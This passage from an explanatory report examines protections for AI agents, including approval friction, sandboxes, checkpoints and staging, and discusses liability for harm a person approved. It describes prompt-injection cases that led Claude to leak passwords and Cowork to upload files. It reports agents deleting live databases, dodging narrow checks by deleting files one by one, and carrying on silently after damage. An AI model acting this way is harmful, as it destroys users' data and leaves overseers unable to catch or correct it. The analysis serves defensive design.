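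Whether the ten seconds are worthwhile depends on the risk, as with checking an agent's steps. Suppose again that a leak takes ten hours to deal with, and that friction raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%. If one request in 1,000 would cause a leak, friction saves about 13 seconds per request on average, slightly more than the ten it takes. If only one in 100,000 would, it saves about a tenth of a second. Adding friction to every prompt therefore wastes time on safe actions, even if it works well on dangerous ones.

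People can also get used to friction. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) studied 104 users of short-video apps for a week and found that a pop-up meant to reduce scrolling worked at first but quickly lost its effect. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' third experiment, one design made people swipe the mouse across the key line. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, but with practice people needed less than five. Practice makes the design much less of a burden, but such a quick movement may eventually become as automatic as a click.

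People also look for ways around friction. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had to disable pasting so that participants couldn't copy the publisher's name without reading it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested a chatbot that required at least 20 words per message. They had to stop people from repeating words to reach the minimum. An agent that required a written reason for every approval would probably get many meaningless ones.

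Chen and Gero compared six kinds of friction with 24 people, and all six increased workload and time taken. Friction helped when people's effort went into the task, but got in the way when it went into meeting the added requirement. A waiting period requires no effort on the task. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers, responses to friction included leaving the AI to run in the background while doing other work. One participant had copied the AI's output word for word when nothing slowed them down, yet rejected the friction outright.

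*Drag or Traction* suggests reducing friction as a session goes on, to avoid what it calls "friction fatigue". That may suit brainstorming, but for dangerous actions it would make approval easiest when the reviewer is most tired. It would be safer to keep the friction but apply it only to the few actions that could do the most harm and are hardest to undo. Ten seconds of typing could be worthwhile for the monthly e-mail to the auditor, but not for a test command that runs 800 times a month in a sandbox.

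However, limiting friction to a few actions creates a loophole. If the user has to type a name only when the agent deletes a whole folder, the agent could delete the files one at a time without triggering the requirement. It might do this without bad intent, while looking for another way to finish the task. To close the loophole, the program would need to count the deletions together and ask for the name once they passed a limit.

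## Sandboxes, checkpoints and undo instead of asking first

If only a few actions deserve a prompt that takes effort to answer, the others need protection that doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. Designers of ordinary software have long had the option of letting people undo their mistakes instead of asking "are you sure?" Raskin, in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (2007), argued that a program should always offer undo instead of a warning when people delete their own work.

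Designers can avoid confirmation prompts for an AI agent in three main ways. A sandbox makes some harm impossible by blocking access to the files or websites the agent would need to cause it. A checkpoint makes harm reversible by saving the earlier state. A draft or staging area holds changes back until the user reviews them together. In the invoice example, a sandbox could stop the agent from sending anything, a checkpoint could restore an invoice it had overwritten, and a draft e-mail would wait in the mailbox until the user sent it.

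### What the sandbox in Claude Code blocks

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and have no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits however a command is worded, so a Python script that tries to delete the user's photos fails just as an ordinary deletion command does.

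A sandbox's file limits and network limits would each be weak without the other. With file limits alone, an agent that followed an attacker's instructions could read a saved password and send it to a website. If the sandbox limited only network access, the agent could add a command to a settings file, and the computer would run it outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the user opened a terminal.

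In October 2025, Anthropic reported that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox can work even when the dangerous instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup but also told Claude to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request would have had little reason to object, because the prompt asked for the transfer. Blocking the connection or keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach would have stopped the leak.

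But a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 41 of the 290 reports involved a sandbox that was too strict for the task or too loose to prevent the harm. Many products offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, so the user has to answer approval prompts again. When the researchers gave Codex commands with hidden destructive effects, it asked to run them outside the sandbox without showing which files they would destroy.

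### What Anthropic had to revise

Some attacks took effect before the user had approved anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the folder's settings first. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run before the user answered. Claude Code now waits for the answer.

A sandbox can also leak files through a website it allows. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed requests to them. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account through those servers. Allowing a website allows everything an agent can do there, which may be much more than the user had in mind. Anthropic then added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's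 own credentials.

Anthropic also matches the strength of isolation to the user's ability to judge commands. Cowork's users often can't read shell commands, so Cowork runs the commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared. At first the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, but this made Cowork unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and left the commands inside. The isolation also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software. Claude Code has a weaker barrier, because a program outside its sandbox can run a command without the sandbox's limits if a tired user clicks "approve".

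### Checkpoints don't cover everything

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days by default.

These checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, returning to a checkpoint won't restore it. Most edits by a second agent working for the first aren't covered either. A user who believes everything is reversible could easily approve a permanent deletion. Version control can fill some of these gaps, but it usually leaves out files that nobody added to it, and the agent may be able to delete the version history.

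Restoring an old version can also destroy someone else's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested undoing an agent's edit to a file after a colleague had edited another paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

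### Holding changes back until a final review

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. These include the 80 cases of automatic approval and 31 of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier, with some overlap. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40% involved some permanent loss.

YoloFS is a file system that lets an agent work without touching the original files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and shows it to the agent as if the original had changed. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. The agent can't apply the changes to the original files itself, so at the end the user reviews the overall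 changes and either applies or discards them.

Undo doesn't protect secrets, because reading a password can't be reversed. YoloFS therefore asks before a command opens files in sensitive places. Suppose the agent builds a program that includes a malicious library, which tries to read the user's login key. An ordinary prompt would show only the build command, which looks harmless. YoloFS names the key file in its prompt, and if the user refuses access, the refusal applies to any program that tries to read the file.

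The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the originals were still intact. In one of these, a script copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent assumed this was part of the job.

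The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. In a separate test of 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. Codex also averaged 0.4.

A program answered the prompts in these tests instead of people, so the results don't show whether users would have rejected the damage in the last three tasks. Users can rubber-stamp a list of 200 changed files as easily as a command. But the list shows what happened rather than what a command might do, and users see it once, when the work is finished.

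Staging also works outside the file system, but only if it covers the route the agent takes. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access key on the user's computer and sent the command straight to Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but commands sent this way took effect at once. Railway recovered the data, but the outage still lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

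Keeping live data out of the agent's reach would have prevented the outage. After Replit's agent deleted a production database in 2025, the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones (Fortune, 2025).

### Which actions undo can reverse

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone saved it in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Common actions differ widely in whether they meet these conditions.

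| Action | What undo can restore | What may remain | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing local files | The earlier version, if a copy exists | Loss of unsaved work | Checkpoint |
| Editing shared files | The earlier text | Decisions colleagues made from the wrong version | Staging, with a merge if others have edited the file |
| Sending a message | At most, the stored copy | Whatever the recipient has read | Draft or approval prompt |
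| Making a payment | Often the money, through a refund | Fees, delays or a seller who won't refund | Spending limit or approval prompt |
| Disclosing a secret | Nothing, though changing a password limits the damage | The recipient's knowledge | Sandbox |

The name of an action often isn't enough to tell how easily it can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, text typed in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. People also classify actions differently. Sufi reviewed draft labels for 148 tools with an AI's help, agreed with 75, and rated most of the others as harder to undo.

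Most agent actions seem to be reversible. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. For this estimate, Claude judged each call separately, with little information about what happened next.

Undo doesn't always remove many prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two agent benchmarks. Asking before every action that changed something would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their own rules, which asked about actions that weren't fully restorable and about some outgoing requests, would have produced 1,904, and saving copies of files first would have removed only one of those. Undo probably saves far more prompts in programming, where much of the work is editing local files.

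Researchers have also done little work on reversing effects outside the agent's own system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a mistake. Even fewer offered a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

### Repairing what undo can't reverse

When an action can't be fully undone, the agent may still be able to limit the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. The agent then deleted the message, checked who still had access, sent the file to the right channel and told the people concerned. Anyone who had already opened the spreadsheet would still know what it contained.

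The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons, each between two recovery plans. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to more thorough ones. But when two people judged the same plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). An agent that follows the average preference could therefore choose a repair that its own user dislikes.

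Li and colleagues used these comparisons to train a model that chooses the best of ten plans proposed by an agent. They tested it on 50 tasks in which an agent had already caused harm on a Linux computer. The model raised the agent's score by 120 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means people would prefer its repair to the unaided agent's about 67% of the time. Giving a model a written list of criteria instead raised the score by 75 points, or about 61%. These scores measure which repair people preferred, so they don't show how much harm was left. The experiment also started after someone had detected the harm, and detecting it can be the hardest part.

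### When asking first is worth it

A program should ask first when the expected loss that review would prevent, after allowing for undo, is greater than the cost of the review. In symbols, it should ask when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*,

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, and *r* is the cost of the review. *L* is the average loss that remains if a harmful action runs and people then use whatever undo is available. If they notice in time with probability *q*, then

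*L* = *q* × (cost of repair) + (1 − *q*) × (full loss).

Suppose an agent needs to run a command that rewrites a folder of local files. One such command in 1,000 destroys 40 hours of work, and reviewing each command takes ten seconds. Assume reviewers catch 13.6% of the destructive commands, the catch rate in Anthropic's trial with paid testers. Without undo, asking first saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × 144,000 seconds, or about 20 seconds per command, which is more than the ten seconds spent on review.

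Now suppose a checkpoint covers the folder and restoring it takes ten minutes. If people notice the damage in time in 83% of cases, the average remaining loss falls from 40 hours to about seven. Asking then saves only 3.4 seconds, so the program should let the command run. A checkpoint can't undo an e-mail, so the program should still ask before sending one that could do 40 hours' worth of damage.

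The result depends heavily on the catch rate. At 5%, the rate Anthropic found after 50 or more prompts, asking saves about seven seconds even without undo. The prompt then takes more time than it saves, and the command needs a sandbox or an automated reviewer instead. The rule also leaves out the effect of each prompt on the next. If fewer prompts keep people more attentive, letting reversible actions run could raise the catch rate for e-mails and payments.

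### If nobody notices in time

Undo helps only if someone notices the harm in time. The 83% in the example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It is the share of cases in which users noticed the harm at once, counting only cases where it was known whether and when they noticed. In about 10% they noticed later, and in 8% they never did, usually because the agent had silently leaked a password. The real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people can't report what they haven't noticed. If users noticed only half of the damage in time, asking first would save 9.8 seconds in the example, almost exactly as long as asking takes.

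Users can't rely on agents to report the harm either. In 68% of the cases where the researchers knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. YoloFS improved on this by showing the agent a list of changes after every command. A product could show the user the same list.

The objection is much weaker against sandboxes and staging than against checkpoints. A sandbox blocks an action whether or not anyone is watching. With staging, nothing happens to the original files until the user applies the changes, so a user who forgets about them loses time but no data. A delayed deletion, by contrast, goes ahead unless someone stops it. If an agent schedules one on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay could run out before anyone returns to work.

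Checkpoints need to last longer than people usually take to discover a mistake. Someone who reconciles invoices once a month might not notice for 31 days that an agent had overwritten a file. By then, Claude Code's default settings could already have deleted the saved copy.

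## Who is responsible for an action a person approved

When an agent does harm that nobody can undo, people want to know who should answer for it. If the agent asked for approval first, the log points to an obvious candidate because it records who clicked "approve" and when, though not whether that person had a realistic chance of spotting the problem.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the public blames the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

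One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane lost the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to keep the plane flying. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. At one point, one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and the controls gave no sign of the conflict to either of them. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

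American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice at the flying they suddenly had to do.

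The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An agent user whose approval prompt hides the raw rows in report.csv is in a similar position. But someone who later reads in the log that the user approved the e-mail can easily blame the user.

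### Blame, liability and discipline

Elish writes about public blame, but a court may reach a different conclusion. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. The ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal but isn't final, because Airbus has announced an appeal to France's highest court (*AF447 Flight*, 2026).

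An employer can also discipline someone, whatever the public or a court thinks. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use and build the system.

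Suppose an accountant approves the invoice e-mail without opening the attachment, and the auditor receives the raw rows. The accountant's moral blame depends on whether they could have noticed the mistake. A supplier seeking compensation would more likely pursue the company, since employers usually answer for mistakes their staff make at work. The company could pay the supplier and still discipline the accountant for not opening the attachment, even if it had never given them time to open it.

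### How a human check can excuse a bad system

Green surveyed 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably do the checking the policies require. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because officials can point to the person who has the final say. An agency can then blame the operator for the algorithm's failures while crediting the algorithm for its successes.

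Green cites a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, asking judges to use discretion doesn't fix the errors and biases that worried the court.

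Part of this argument is weaker for agents. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people do, so checking a prediction can be harder than making one. But an agent's mistake is often about what its user wanted, which the user already knows. For example, an accountant doesn't need to outperform the agent to know that the auditor should receive only totals. Green's point about excuses applies more directly to agents, because a company that can point to an approval prompt has less reason to limit what its agent can do.

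### What a named approver needs

There is a good case for keeping a named approver. Someone whose name goes on a decision has a reason to check it, and other people know whom to ask about it. The approver also has one last chance to stop the action, and even an inattentive reviewer stops some harm.

But approval prompts work only when users can recognise a mistake and intervene, as Data & Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* points out. For the invoice e-mail, the accountant needs time to open the file, information about where its rows came from, the skill to tell raw data from totals, and the authority to refuse without their manager punishing them for the delay.

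Time is often the easiest of these to check. An employer that expects staff to spend a minute on each of 200 prompts a day has to set aside three hours and 20 minutes for approvals. If it sets aside only 20 minutes, it can't honestly claim that each approval reflects a person's judgement.

If one of these conditions was missing, the approver can still be the right person to explain what happened. That is a useful form of accountability, but it doesn't justify making them bear the consequences.

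### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

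The Act therefore treats over-reliance as a known danger. But knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily overcome it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, while one that fixes code or e-mails invoices generally wouldn't.

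As of December 2026, these obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

### What product terms make users responsible for

Product terms already assign responsibility, mostly to the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make people who use Dots and similar features responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. They must also monitor their accounts and promptly report mistaken purchases to their bank or payment provider.

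Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its products for individuals, users are responsible for "all Actions" and should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. The terms limit Anthropic's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, however much a leak cost them. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from their use. These clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and some jurisdictions restrict them.

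Neither company's terms distinguish between actions the user approved and actions that ran automatically, so under the contract, a user who never saw a prompt is as responsible as one who clicked "approve". But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a supplier whose data leaked could still try to sue the user, the user's employer or the agent's maker.

Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026 and found that all four shifted risk to the user. It proposes that providers instead accept defined duties, such as confidentiality or asking for confirmation. For example, a provider could promise that its agent will never buy anything without approval, and cover the cost if it does.

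### What courts and regulators have decided

It is unclear whether courts will accept this division of responsibility. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability for harm to consumers as an open question. In August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law had no clear answer.

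A German ruling on AI search summaries offers some guidance, though it concerned statements rather than actions. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes the case, in which Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich rejected that defence and held Google directly liable.

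The maker of an agent might similarly argue that the user could have checked the action before approving it. That argument would be stronger than Google's, because an agent's user chooses the task and answers a direct question about the action, while people who read a search summary haven't approved anything. The Munich ruling therefore doesn't settle how much responsibility an approval shifts to the user, although it suggests that the user's ability to check may not be enough by itself to clear the maker.

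In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) and the data scientist Nathan Sanders discuss the same ruling. According to Heaton, they treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This is easy to apply to Google, which built the summaries and showed them to the public. It is harder to apply when a customer uses another company's agent, because both the customer and the company could be said to deploy it.

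*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. This position stops a company from blaming its software, but regulators may still have to decide which of several companies is responsible. For example, PocketOS was using Cursor's agent when the agent deleted PocketOS's database. The agent ran on Anthropic's model and sent its command to Railway.

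### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the skills people need to oversee them. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognising when an agent does it badly. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

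Training an agent on users' approvals could make careful review even less likely. If tired users approve anything that sounds plausible, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

They also object that companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them few ways to do so. They want developers to let people review related actions together, and to automate checks that need no judgement. They say employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, stop rewarding volume and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. If a reviewer missed a seeded test, the employer could give them a break or more training. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results in performance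 reviews.

The evidence for lost skills is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from people writing essays with a chatbot, and from developers' own accounts. In Anthropic's trial, the catch rate was far lower late in a session than early on, and one session is too short for people to forget how to read a command. A break might help with that decline, but an accountant who had forgotten how to reconcile invoices would need practice.

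Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that following a series of actions is much harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That seems a fair reason not to wait for people to adapt. But most of their remedies for employers don't help someone who uses an agent at home, with no colleague to take over and nobody to schedule breaks.

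### When the company knows that people miss dangerous requests

Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that the Paris court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" and found that the companies could have prevented it by dealing sooner with known risks, including iced sensors and inadequate pilot training. The same reasoning should apply to approval prompts. A company that knows its users catch few dangerous requests can foresee that a prompt will often fail, and has a duty to look for better protection. The user's click then excuses the company much less, at least morally.

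Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a consultant's prediction, so companies can't yet rely on it as a statement of the law.

If knowledge increases responsibility, companies have a reason not to measure their users' catch rate. Anthropic measured it and published an embarrassing result, while a competitor that never did can say it didn't know. Green's proposal for governments would remove this advantage. An agency would have to show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve its case, before the agency could use an algorithm. An employer could similarly run seeded tests before counting approvals as a safeguard.

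Anthropic responded to the low catch rate by making an automated reviewer the default. The user remains responsible under the contract, but their choice was much less specific than approving a particular e-mail. Anthropic built the reviewer, wrote its rules and turned it on, so the company should bear more of the blame when the reviewer wrongly allows an action. The user still controls the instructions and the approval mode.

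The table suggests where moral responsibility mainly lies in four versions of the invoice leak.

| What happened | Who is mainly responsible | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a prompt that clearly showed the raw rows | The user | The employer gave them hundreds of prompts and no time to read them |
| The user approved a prompt that hid the raw rows | The maker of the agent | The user had been told to open every attachment and had time to do it |
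| An automated reviewer allowed the e-mail and no person saw it | The maker of the reviewer | The user never said that the auditor should get only totals |
| The reviewer blocked the e-mail and the user overrode it | The user | The reason given for the block was too vague to understand |

Employers complicate all four cases because they often choose the agent and its settings for their staff. A company that requires automatic review can't fairly discipline an accountant for approving an e-mail the accountant never saw. The company could still ask why the accountant hadn't told the agent what the auditor was allowed to receive, provided it had taught the accountant that the agent needed that information.
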